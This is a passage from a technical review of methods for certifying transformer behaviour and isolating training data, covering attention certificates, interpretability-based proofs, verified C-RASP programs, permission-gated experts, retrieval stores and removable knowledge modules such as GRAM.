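Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the products are the obstacle. If the query can vary and each token can move within a box, finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so probably no method is always both exact and fast. An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case if the query is fixed, or for any query if the attacker has to choose replacement tokens from a list.

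This result suggests another possible use for restricted wiring. Suppose only the tokens of a web page can change. In the first layer, the query at an answer position depends on the token there and not on the page, so it is fixed and the worst case is easy to compute. After the answer position has read the page, its query in the next layer can vary, which makes the worst case hard to compute again. A mask that delayed or limited such reading might therefore make a model easier to certify even if it did not block the page altogether, though Ataei did not test this.

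For varying queries, Ataei gives an approximate certificate whose error limit shrinks roughly with the square of the allowed change. In tests on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, the certificate's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of standard bound propagation. Much of an attention head's apparent fragility can therefore come from the checking method. But each test covered a single head and applied changes directly to the vectors it reads. A certificate for the whole model would also have to track how the heads' errors combine through later layers.

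### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Each certificate described so far covers one input and its neighbours. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) aimed to prove something about a model's accuracy over all its inputs. They sought a short proof by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained weights carry out a task.

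"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward network, and only 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run each model on all of them. Doing so proves the model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, and is the longest of the paper's proofs. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, so this method is infeasible for ordinary text.

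Gross and colleagues found that the head in the trained models attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

To turn their explanation of a model into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take the model's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights in this architecture. If the researchers have misunderstood the model, the bound is low but still valid. A safety case could therefore use an explanation without assuming that it is correct.

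They built 102 such strategies. The table gives a selection, with proof length measured by the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a simplified account of attention and of the path around it | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
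| The same simplified account, with cruder bounds on what it leaves out | 2²² | about 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies heavily on the architecture. Because the model has one attention head and no feed-forward network, its output is the sum of what the head copies and what travels directly from the last token. The proof can check these parts separately and consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. This decomposition holds for any weights, but the high accuracy depends on what the model learned.

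Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees of accuracy because no explanation covers a trained network completely. In these models, one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for most of the matrix that compares queries and keys. The remainder looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof must assume that all the unexplained parts combine in the most harmful way. If 100 independent errors are each plus or minus 0.01, their sum is typically about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. Each further component can multiply this gap, and the proved accuracy can fall to almost nothing even though the model works well.

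Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as the main obstacle to larger proofs. Weight-sparse circuits should help somewhat, because most of their connections are exactly zero and leave no remainder to account for.

### Certifying what attention heads do

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain larger models but prove much narrower claims about them. One such claim is that a certain head gives the most attention to a certain token, both on the original input and when every token's vector changes slightly. Their method represents sets of vectors by polynomials, so in some models it can represent the products of queries and keys exactly. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1.

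Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences containing a repeated name. On the original sentences, the first head behaved as described in all 60 cases and the second in 36. When each entry of the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, they could certify the first head's behaviour in every case but the second's in only 1.7%. At 0.001, they could still certify the first head's behaviour in 95% of cases, but at 0.002 certification failed for that head too.

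These changes are very small. For BERT-tiny, a small text model, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word with another. Zhang and colleagues also tested the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a user might type. For the better of two BERT-tiny heads, they certified the most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases.

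The proofs for the first layer are complete. For deeper layers, the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and has to bound the approximation error. A provable bound exists, but the main experiments use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so their results for deeper layers are empirical rather than proved. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 combinations of inputs and perturbation sizes.

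The largest model was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights. The method certified 41.1% of cases, although a search found no violation in 90.9%. The method took about 45 minutes per sample. The table shows the trade-off between model size and the strength of the claim.

| Work | Largest model | What may change | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,320 weights | any input | accuracy over all inputs |
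| Liu and colleagues | small sentiment models, including TinyBERT | vectors of selected words | the predicted label |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | vectors read by one head | the output of that head |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million weights | all token vectors, very slightly | attention patterns, with sampled error estimates in deeper layers |

None of these results comes close to certifying how a current chatbot will respond to an arbitrary prompt. The last three also relied little on architectural limits on information flow, since the models were ordinary transformers. These models are hard to certify partly because their attention is unrestricted.

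### Programs that a checker can verify

A more radical alternative is to replace the network with a program in a language simple enough to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues do this in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) with C-RASP, a small language based on counting. Its operations resemble what attention can compute. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn from short inputs and then perform on longer ones.

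A C-RASP program can check whether brackets match. At each position, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far. The text is valid if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end. The program rejects "[]][" because, although the totals are equal, the first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and give them to an existing verification tool, which can prove, for inputs of any length, that two programs always agree or that one accepts only what the other accepts. A second tool learns programs from examples by making small random changes and mostly keeping the improvements. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds for each test problem.

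C-RASP programs can be checked almost entirely because the language is so restricted. Attention can only count, and every intermediate result has a definite meaning, so no part of the computation is left unexplained. But the restriction also severely limits what the programs can do. C-RASP can't determine whether a text contains an even number of a's, for instance, and it is far too limited to hold a conversation. Even within the language, no method can answer every question about every program, so the checker may fail to reach a result.

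The guarantee also covers only the program, which Jiang and colleagues learn from examples of the task, not from the weights of a trained transformer. A transformer that learned from the same examples could behave differently on some other input, and the proof would not show this. For a narrow task, the safest use would be to run the verified program instead of the transformer.

### Which safety properties a certificate can express

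The specifications in these studies are short and exact: the label must not change, the output must be the largest number, the brackets must match. Some real safety requirements can take this form. *CertVLA* (2026), for example, applies double masking to models that control robots from camera images. It limits how far a patch can shift the robot's predicted action if the patch fits inside one of the masks. This limit doesn't show that the action is good, and experiments are needed to test whether the robot can still do its job with part of the view hidden.

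Stability is also harder to define for text than for images. A sticker on a stop sign has a maximum size and leaves the rest of the sign visible. An attacker who controls a web page can replace every word on it, so a certificate for small changes to the page would be irrelevant. The PatchGuard argument could apply to text if the system had enough trustworthy evidence elsewhere to outweigh the page. This would not solve the earlier invoice problem, because there the page is the only source of the amount.

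For broader requirements, the hard part is writing the scoring rule. The approach of Gross and colleagues can in principle bound the average of any score, given precise definitions of the score and the distribution of inputs. The requirement that the output be the largest of four numbers is precise enough to score, but the requirement that it not help anyone build a weapon is not, because the same chemistry may help a student or a terrorist. In practice, a developer might use another neural network to score the answers. A proof could then show that the first network rarely produces anything the second would flag, but the value of that proof would depend on how accurately the second network judges answers.

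## Experiments that keep training data in separate experts or stores

The proofs and certificates so far concern the inputs a network receives while it runs. A network's outputs can also reveal its training data. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all its internal repositories, although each engineer may open only some of them. Any engineer could then receive suggestions based on code they aren't allowed to see. The company could train only on code that everybody may read, but the assistant would be worse. It could train a separate model for every possible set of permissions, but 50 repositories allow 2⁵⁰ sets, about a quadrillion.

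Tiwari and colleagues instead train one small expert for each security domain, a portion of the data with its own access permission. For each query, the system runs only experts that the user may access.

### Non-interference for training data

Their definition extends the one for programs. Write the training data as D = {d₁, …, dₘ}, one part for each domain, and let a be the set of domains that a user may access. Two datasets agree on a, written D =ₐ D′, if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a. Let M_D(a, x) be the distribution of possible outputs when a model trained on D answers query x for this user. The model satisfies non-interference if, for every x,

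D =ₐ D′ ⇒ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

The definition compares two companies that train models by the same method, using the same permitted files but completely different forbidden ones. Both models must give the user every possible answer with the same probability. One company's forbidden domains may be empty, so the other company's model must behave as if it had never been trained on its forbidden data. The definition also covers when the output ends, which closes the gap that the endless loop exposed in the definition for programs.

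A system meets the definition if it satisfies three requirements:

- Each domain's data changes only the weights of its own expert, and all shared weights come from public data.
- The choice of experts depends only on the query, public data and permitted domains.
- The rule for combining the experts' outputs depends only on those same things.

Every number used to compute the output is then independent of the forbidden data, whatever the experts have learned, so the guarantee is structural.

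### How a router leaks when the forbidden expert is off

Designers can easily meet the requirement about weights and overlook the one about routing. Suppose a company keeps finance files in domain A, legal files in domain B, and files about a secret project in domain C. A user may access A and B. The company trained a separate expert on each domain but trained the router on all three, and it switches off expert C for this user. The user's query mentions a firm called Kestrel. The table gives the router's scores in two cases with the same finance and legal files.

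| Files in C | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Expert that answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of Kestrel | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Many contracts with Kestrel | 1 | 2 | 5, but blocked | B |

In the second case, the router has learned from C that text about Kestrel tends to be contracts, which the legal expert, B, predicts well, so training raised B's score along with C's. Expert C never runs, but the user gets a legal answer instead of a financial one and could infer that the secret project involves contracts with Kestrel. The two datasets have the same A and B but produce different outputs, so non-interference fails. If A's score came only from finance files and B's only from legal files, nothing in C could change either score.

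*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) draws the same distinction. An auditor can check from a log of routing events that no private expert ran during an unauthorised request, but this does not show that training kept the private data out of all the other weights. Even the log check depends on a large trusted base, including the identity service, the code that turns permissions into a mask, the signed model files, and separate caches for each request. The server must also prevent leaks between users in the same batch.

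Some other access controls do not isolate training data at all. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the internal vectors of a single model towards answers that the user is allowed to see. The forbidden information stays in the weights that produce those answers, so this method can provide measured isolation at best. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, which uses a key in the prompt to choose an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a fixed model. LOCKET controls which adapter the model uses but not what that adapter has learned, and it does not protect against a stolen key.

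### Three routers, one of them flawed

Tiwari and colleagues built one router for cases where the user names a text's domain. It uses a precomputed table of how well each expert predicts text from each domain, and reads only the entries for permitted domains. If the user names no domain, a second router uses BERT, a publicly available language model, to turn the start of the text into a vector, and compares it with an average vector for each permitted domain. It adds a bonus that grows with a domain's share of the permitted training data. Both routers satisfy the definition, provided that nobody uses forbidden data to tune settings such as the size of the bonus.

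For very large numbers of domains, they offer a faster router that sorts the domains into clusters beforehand and searches only the cluster nearest to the query. The router recomputes each cluster's centre from the permitted domains. They state that this router is also secure, but the clusters are formed using all the domains, including forbidden ones.

In a simplified example of the problem, the vectors are positions on a line, and the permitted domains A and B are at 0 and 4. If the forbidden domain C is at 10, sorting the three into two clusters puts A and B together, and a query at 1 activates both experts. If C is at 1 instead, A and C form one cluster and B the other, so the same query activates only A, and the forbidden data has changed the output. The company could fix this by recomputing the clusters for each set of permissions, or by using the slower router, which takes only 0.16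 seconds for 10,000 domains.

The system runs up to three experts and averages their predictions for the next token. Each expert's weight in the average is proportional to the probability it assigned to the text so far. With two experts, if A assigned the text twice the probability that B did, A gets two thirds of the weight and B gets one third. This calculation uses only the text and permitted experts, so it is secure.

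### What separate experts cost

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, with adapters as the experts. The domains were 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table compares each method with a model trained only on public data.

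| Training | Perplexity on Reddit text | Perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all domains permitted | 38% lower | 44% to 62% lower |
| One model trained on all domains, no isolation | 48% lower | about 75% lower |

The headline results of 38% and 44% to 62% are therefore gains over public-only training. The separate experts had about 19% higher perplexity on text than models trained without restrictions, and 1.5 to 2.2 times the perplexity on code. The headline results are also for a user with access to everything. The average gain was 11.5% for a user with access to a single Reddit community. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because models trained without isolation on only the permitted data also did worse when there was less of it. The averages include the flawed router, but it performed slightly worse than the secure router it replaces, so leaving it out should not reduce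 the gains.

Running three experts at the same time on three graphics processors added at most 1.9% to latency, for generating 500 tokens. Merging the experts' weights first avoids the extra hardware but reduces the gain on Reddit text from 38% to 29%.

### Comparison with differential privacy

The usual way to protect private training data is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. A training method f satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of outcomes,

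Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If δ is negligible, ε = 1 means one person's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, while ε = 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. Developers meet the condition by capping each training example's effect on the weights and adding random noise.

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) compares differential privacy with non-interference. Setting ε and δ to zero would remove all leakage, but a single model for all users would then have to ignore the private data. Non-interference avoids this problem by giving different users different outputs, which permitted data may influence without limit but forbidden data may not influence at all.

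Differential privacy is also weak when many documents contain the same secret. If 1,000 documents describe one project and each is protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for the whole group is only ε = 1,000, which provides no meaningful protection. Each Reddit domain in Tiwari and colleagues' tests contained between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. They accept, however, that differential privacy may suit a service with millions of users better, because a separate expert for each user would be too expensive.

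Developers can combine the two methods. *NoEsis* (Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) trained a small code-completion model on Python, Java and Go, treating each language as a private domain. With complete isolation, the Go expert has only 2,000 training files and cannot benefit from the 100,000 Python files. The researchers therefore trained 32 shared vectors on all three languages with differential privacy at ε = 1, and placed them before every input. They then trained a separate adapter for each language without noise. The table gives code-completion accuracy in percent.

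| Method | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, nothing shared | 68.3 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| Separate adapters and private shared vectors | 69.1 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| One whole model trained with differential privacy | 36.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

Shared vectors trained without noise would have done slightly better. Compared with them, complete isolation did about one to three percentage points worse. But Romijnders and colleagues found that sharing without noise leaks information about the training data. An attacker used the Go version of the model to try to tell which Java files had been in the training data. The attack scored 65.4% without noise and 55.7% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Their guarantee covers single documents, so the shared vectors may still reveal what many files in a domain have in common.

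### Experts from separate data owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested separate experts on a larger scale, for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. The starting point was a model of 7 billion weights trained on public web text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert, then trains the copy on private data alongside the original, keeping the original and the attention layers fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public one, the experts can later work together without joint training.

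The router gives expert i the score rᵢ · x + bᵢ, where x is the vector at the current position, bᵢ is a negative adjustment, and rᵢ is a vector learned from the data of that expert's owner. The complete router is a stack of these rᵢ vectors, so the developer can withdraw an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and its rᵢ.

In an optional final step, each owner selects public documents that resemble its private data, and the developer tunes all the lists together on the combined selection. Each owner's private data then influences the scores of other experts through the choice of public documents, and deleting that owner's expert does not undo this. Strict non-interference requires either skipping this step or repeating it after every withdrawal.

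The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for a version with four experts: public text, mathematics, code and educational text.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate experts, no joint tuning of the router | 46.7 |
| Separate experts, with joint tuning | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted experts, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted experts, twice the compute, same data | 51.5 |

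Strict isolation therefore did not lower the score at equal training compute, but the isolated model scored 4.8 points below a model that used twice the compute to train on all the data. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. Calculated from their table averages, the improvement is about 30% for this test and 24% for a larger one with eight experts and 31 tasks.

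The eight-expert model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them at a time, so it also takes much more computation to run than the public model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) calls memory use a major drawback of the design and replaces some full-size experts with smaller ones.

This isolation protects an owner from users who cannot access its expert, but not from someone who has the expert's weights. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and made ten attempts to recover each document. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the mathematical data, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% from a model that had never trained on that data. They recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data. The router can also reveal information about an owner's documents, because each owner's list starts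 as the average vector of a sample of them. *MetaMoE* (2026) proposes blending public documents into the average to hide this information, although FlexOlmo's later training already changes the list somewhat.

### Private documents in a separate store

A developer can also isolate private data by never training on it. The weights come from public data, and at run time software searches only the documents that the user may open. Wutschitz and colleagues write D_U for the documents that every member of a group U may access. The output is

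f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)

where g is the public model. Any two datasets with the same D_U give the same output, so non-interference follows immediately. If Alice and Charlie write a report together, the assistant may use only documents that both of them may open. When somebody loses access to a document, the software can stop using it at once, whereas a model fine-tuned for that person would need retraining.

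They tested this with GPT-3 on scientific articles, treating the articles' authors as users. The model received the first tenth of an abstract and predicted the rest. The table gives the model's perplexity on two collections.

| Method | Elsevier articles | arXiv articles |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all the articles | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Search of the authors' other articles | 9.7 | 10.6 |
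| Search of a random author's articles | 11.2 | 13.2 |

Searching permitted documents worked better than training on everything. But fine-tuning barely helped on one collection and made results worse on the other, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well good unrestricted training could work. Tiwari and colleagues regard search and training as complementary. Search can supply a few facts, but it makes the input longer and is less suited to teaching a model a new writing style or the knowledge of a whole field.

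Wrong labels can defeat this guarantee too. Wutschitz and colleagues give the example of an attacker who quietly grants a victim access to a document full of false information, which the system may then use in an answer.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) separates text by legal risk. It trains the model's weights only on low-risk text with permissive licences and puts the rest in a store. To predict a word, the model finds similar contexts in the store and combines the words that followed them with its own prediction. Without the store, the model did poorly on kinds of text that were missing from the licensed data. Adding the store greatly narrowed the performance gap to Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and sometimes closed it. If a publisher objects, its text can be deleted from the store, and the weights need no change because they never depended on that text.

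### Models trained to look facts up

Other researchers want to keep facts out of the weights even when the training text contains them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's place of birth, and put 54.6 million of them in a database. In the training text, a database lookup and its answer accompany each fact. The model learns to write the lookup, but the training loss leaves out the tokens of the answer:

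loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over tokens xₜ outside the answers

Memorising an answer therefore does not help the model predict it. This discourages memorisation but does not rule it out, because the model still reads the answers when it predicts later words, and the marking program can miss other mentions of the same fact. How much ends up in the weights can only be found by measuring it, whereas a store of documents that nobody trained on offers a structural guarantee of isolation.

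Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Co-LMLM*. Their model searches with an internal vector instead of a written lookup, and its store can contain any kind of text. They then blocked the model's access to the store to test what it could do with its weights alone. The scores below, in percent, are for models with 360 million weights trained on 90 billion tokens of web text.

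| Test | Standard model | Model with store | Same model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Keeping facts in the store, outside the weights, raised accuracy on every test, and performance on general language tasks stayed close to the standard model's. On SimpleQA, this tiny model was about as accurate as GPT-4o mini. However, the developer has to mark facts throughout the training text and maintain a very large store. Nobody has yet tested whether the advantage persists in large models.

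With the store off, the model still completed a third of the T-REx statements. Some of those answers may be guesses, since the context often narrows down a person's nationality or profession. On PopQA, it scored nearly as well as the standard model, so the method had removed little of what an ordinary model of this size can recall or guess on that test.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a model still gave individual facts after they were deleted from its database. They used a model with 382 million weights from the earlier project and ran 12,228 trials, deleting each fact along with its known aliases. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of trials. With lookups enabled, it did so in 0.7% of trials with the original database and in 13.6% with databases built to contain many related entries. For example,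 after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model found an entry for the seat of the US government and answered "Washington, D.C." The software was set to return the closest entry even when nothing matched well, which made retrieving a related entry more likely.

The figure of 0.11% may understate what the weights contain. In these trials, a disabled lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to answer from memory. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from attempting lookups, and it answered far more questions, but the models and tests also differed.

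A model's failure to answer questions about a fact is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that an ordinary model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use after further training. The model failed every test question about them, but the statements kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training.

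### Skills that permitted data can teach

Exact isolation means that a user without access to a domain gets the answers of a model that never trained on it. That model could still learn the same information from permitted data, because isolation controls only where information comes from.

Tiwari and colleagues observed this in a test where they denied access to the Reddit community or code repository that a text came from. Predictions became much worse when they permitted few other domains, but when they permitted many, the model lost little of its advantage over public-only training because it had learned nearly the same things from the other domains. Combining sources can also produce abilities that no single source provides. Shi and colleagues found that several experts together improved results on some benchmarks where no expert had helped alone.

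This overlap helps an engineer who lacks access to one repository, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill. Deleting an expert trained on virology journals leaves what the model learned about viruses from textbooks, patents and forum posts in other domains. To withhold the skill, the developer would have to sort the training data by what a model could learn from it instead of by who may read it, and find nearly every relevant document.

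## Experiments on modules that can be removed

A developer who has sorted the training data by subject can try to confine a skill such as virology to one part of a network, then delete that part before release. The deletion removes the skill only if the rest of the network cannot perform it. Researchers check this by ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring what the network can no longer do.

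### Separable functions in ordinary networks

Removing a skill would be easiest if ordinary training already put different skills in different places. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for this by training a network, freezing its weights, and learning a mask that switched off every weight a subtask didn't need. One task was to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal in the input. The two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, a feed-forward network tended to add the numbers even if the signal indicated multiplication.

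In another task, the network received four numbers and had to return a + b and c + d. It could have used the same weights for both sums, but it learned addition separately for each. When the researchers removed the weights that a recurrent network needed for a + b, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on the other. The weights a network used depended more on the positions of its inputs and outputs than on the operation it performed. This makes a skill harder to delete, because deleting one copy can leave another intact.

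Mixture-of-experts models look more promising, since software can switch off their experts one by one. Developers who want to shrink such a model often delete the experts that run least or have the weakest activity. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict how much an expert matters. They used OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer, along with one Qwen model and one DeepSeek model. At 200 positions in a text, they switched off the active expert that a statistic ranked highest, then the one it ranked lowest, and compared the damage. In 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, they found no reliable prediction.

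In OLMoE, they also removed several experts at once from a single layer, starting with those the router weighted most heavily. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to giving the correct next token about 8% less probability. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431, or about 14% and 35% less probability. The test text came from Wikipedia, so the average could hide the loss of a rare skill. Still, knowing how often an expert runs on virology questions isn't enough for a developer to predict what deleting it would remove.

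In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) got much sharper effects by blocking single experts in a model with about 80 million weights. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 tiny experts, and each expert reads one direction in the vector space and writes along one direction. The router chooses the experts whose stored positions are closest to the token's position. On prompts that called for words about time, blocking one expert cut the probability of such words by 33.7%. Blocking another cut the probability of geographic words by 23.2%, and blocking random experts had no effect. But for number words and for connectives such as "moreover", blocking the targeted expert changed almost nothing, because the router rarely picked it for the test prompts.

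The two results are compatible because Engmann and colleagues measured the average loss on ordinary text, while Ternovtsii and Bilak measured the probability of particular words on prompts that needed them. Even in the successful cases, about two thirds or more of that probability remained, so other parts of the network must also produce those words. Ternovtsii and Bilak counted only about 15% of the experts as having a single clear meaning. Neither study found a component that contained a whole skill and nothing else, which is why other researchers try to create one during training.

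### Gradient routing

Training adjusts each weight w using its gradient, a number that describes how a small change in w would change the loss on the current batch of text. Gradient routing adds a switch that depends on the label of the text:

w ← w − η · m(w, label) · ∂loss/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and m is 1 if text with this label may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose m is 0 for most of the network's weights whenever the text is about virology. The network still uses all its weights to predict that text, but it can store what it learns from the text only in the few weights that can change, which the developer later deletes.

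Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this idea into GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They widen every feed-forward layer of a transformer with small modules, one for each restricted subject. For an incoming vector h, the layer computes

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the core's feed-forward network, which always runs. The core also includes the attention layers and everything else that the modules share. E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router. During training, the batch's label determines which module runs, and afterwards the developer chooses.

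The table shows what happens to each kind of batch with the settings from the main experiment.

| Training batch | What runs | What the batch updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of batches | core | core |
| General text, 20% of batches | core and one random module | core and that module |
| Virology text, about half of batches | core and virology module | virology module only |
| Virology text, the other half | core and virology module | core and virology module |

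Running a random module on some general text trains the core to work whether or not a module is on. Occasionally letting restricted text update the core improves the knowledge that all the modules use, but it weakens the isolation.

### The compute ratio

To measure how much a deletion removes, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer that trained on all the data. They define

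compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the same loss) / (steps in the baseline's full training)

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 3.00 after 5,000 steps and 2.80 at the end. If a GRAM model has a loss of 3.00 on virology text after its virology module has been deleted, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. A model that did better than the baseline would score above 1.

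In this example, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss only 7% higher than the baseline's, because late training steps improve a model much less than early ones. It does not mean that half the knowledge has gone. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above zero, since general English and science help it predict one. It is therefore more useful to compare the ratio with that of a separate model trained without the restricted data, an approach called filtering.

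### Deleting four subjects

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a model with 26 million weights trained on children's stories. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The table gives average compute ratios, and its last column shows how far a little fine-tuning on the removed topics restored them. MaxEnt is an unlearning method, which tries to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned.

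| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a module thus had nearly the same effect as never training on the topic. In a further test with 20 restricted topics instead of 4, the gap between kept and removed topics narrowed only slightly.

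The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects, with only about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers put ordinary scientific papers in the general data so that learning what a paper looks like would not count as part of a module's effect.

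With the virology module on, the model reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology text. Deleting modules raised the loss on the restricted subjects about as much as filtering did, and left performance on general text close to the baseline. Filtering required a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects compared, while GRAM required only one run in total. All four modules also worked when switched on together, although the model had never trained that way, so a single model offers 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

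The researchers then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover a deleted subject. The attacker had about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the original text on that subject, and could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM and filtering resisted this about equally well, but fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the subject even in a filtered model, which would be learning it for the first time.

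A simpler method did about as well in this experiment. The developer trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains an adapter for each restricted subject. Deleting the adapters restores exactly the model that existed before any restricted training, which is a structural guarantee if the labels are correct. But GRAM's modules combined better than the adapters, which interfered with one another, and GRAM also worked better when labels were missing.

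### Restricted data in GRAM's core

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a project summary by Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the work, simplifies the method by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text. In the 800-million-weight model, about half the restricted batches also updated the general weights. Virology text therefore changed weights that remain after the virology module is removed, so non-interference fails. The experiments support isolation only as a measured result.

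Roland and colleagues used the children's stories to test how much this sharing matters. When restricted batches never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on the topics kept and 0.69 on the topics removed. When restricted batches always updated the core, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Stricter isolation thus removed more of the model's ability on the removed topics but also made it worse on the rest.

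Even the strictest setting in that test would not support a proof, because some general batches run with a module on. Suppose the virology module helps predict a word in a news article about influenza. The core then gets a smaller correction for that word than it would without the module, and the difference depends on the virology papers. Restricted data can therefore influence the core without updating it directly.

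To close this path too, the developer would have to train the core with every module off. In another test on the stories, this training gave a ratio of 0.98 on general text with the modules deleted, but only 0.87 with one switched on, because the modules had never learned to work on general text. If the labels were right, the two restrictions together would give the same exact isolation described for separate experts in the previous section.

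### Missing labels and larger models

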